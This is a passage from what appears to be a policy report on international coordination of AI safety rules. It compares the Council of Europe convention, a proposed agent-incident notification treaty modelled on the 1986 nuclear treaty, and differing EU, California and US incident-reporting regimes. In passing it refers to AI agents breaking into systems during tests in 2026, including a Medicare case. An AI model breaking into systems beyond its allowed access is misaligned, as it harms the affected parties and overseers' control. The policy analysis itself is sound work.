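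The EU, Britain and the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that deals mainly with human rights and democracy, in September 2024. It generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so most of the tests that went wrong in 2026 would fall outside it.

A better model might be the 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It obliges a country to warn others quickly if radioactive material could cross its borders after an accident. A similar treaty for agents could require a developer to tell its own government about a break-in abroad, and require that government to warn the victim's government. In the Medicare case, the Australian government might then have heard from the US government within days of OpenAI's discovery instead of four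 weeks later. The US government might find such a treaty easier to accept because it would not need a new oversight body.

### Gaps, duplicated work and lessons

Many supporters of a global agreement argue that the present mixture of rules is itself a danger. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, said that fragmented rules send mixed signals to developers and investors, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) lists competing definitions and differing national priorities among the obstacles to cooperation.

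Differing definitions cause extra work. After one break-in, a developer's lawyers may have to decide whether it was a "serious incident" under EU law and a "critical safety incident" under California law, which set different reporting deadlines. But much of the other paperwork overlaps, and a large developer can afford the rest.

Differences between the laws can also close gaps. California's law covers unreleased models that may fall outside the AI Act, while the EU's lower computation threshold covers models that California's does not. If all three governments had adopted the same text in 2025, they might all have made the same mistake, perhaps by requiring reports only after a death or a catastrophe.

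In theory, governments can learn from one another, and some have. New York, for instance, copied California's thresholds. But governments can learn only from results they can see. The American testing framework and California's incident reports are not public, and the EU has barely begun to enforce its rules for models.

The incident report would be the most useful thing to standardise. If the AI Office, California and AISI used the same form and could share the answers confidentially, a developer would describe each break-in only once, and officials could compare cases across borders. Each government could still decide what the developer must do next.
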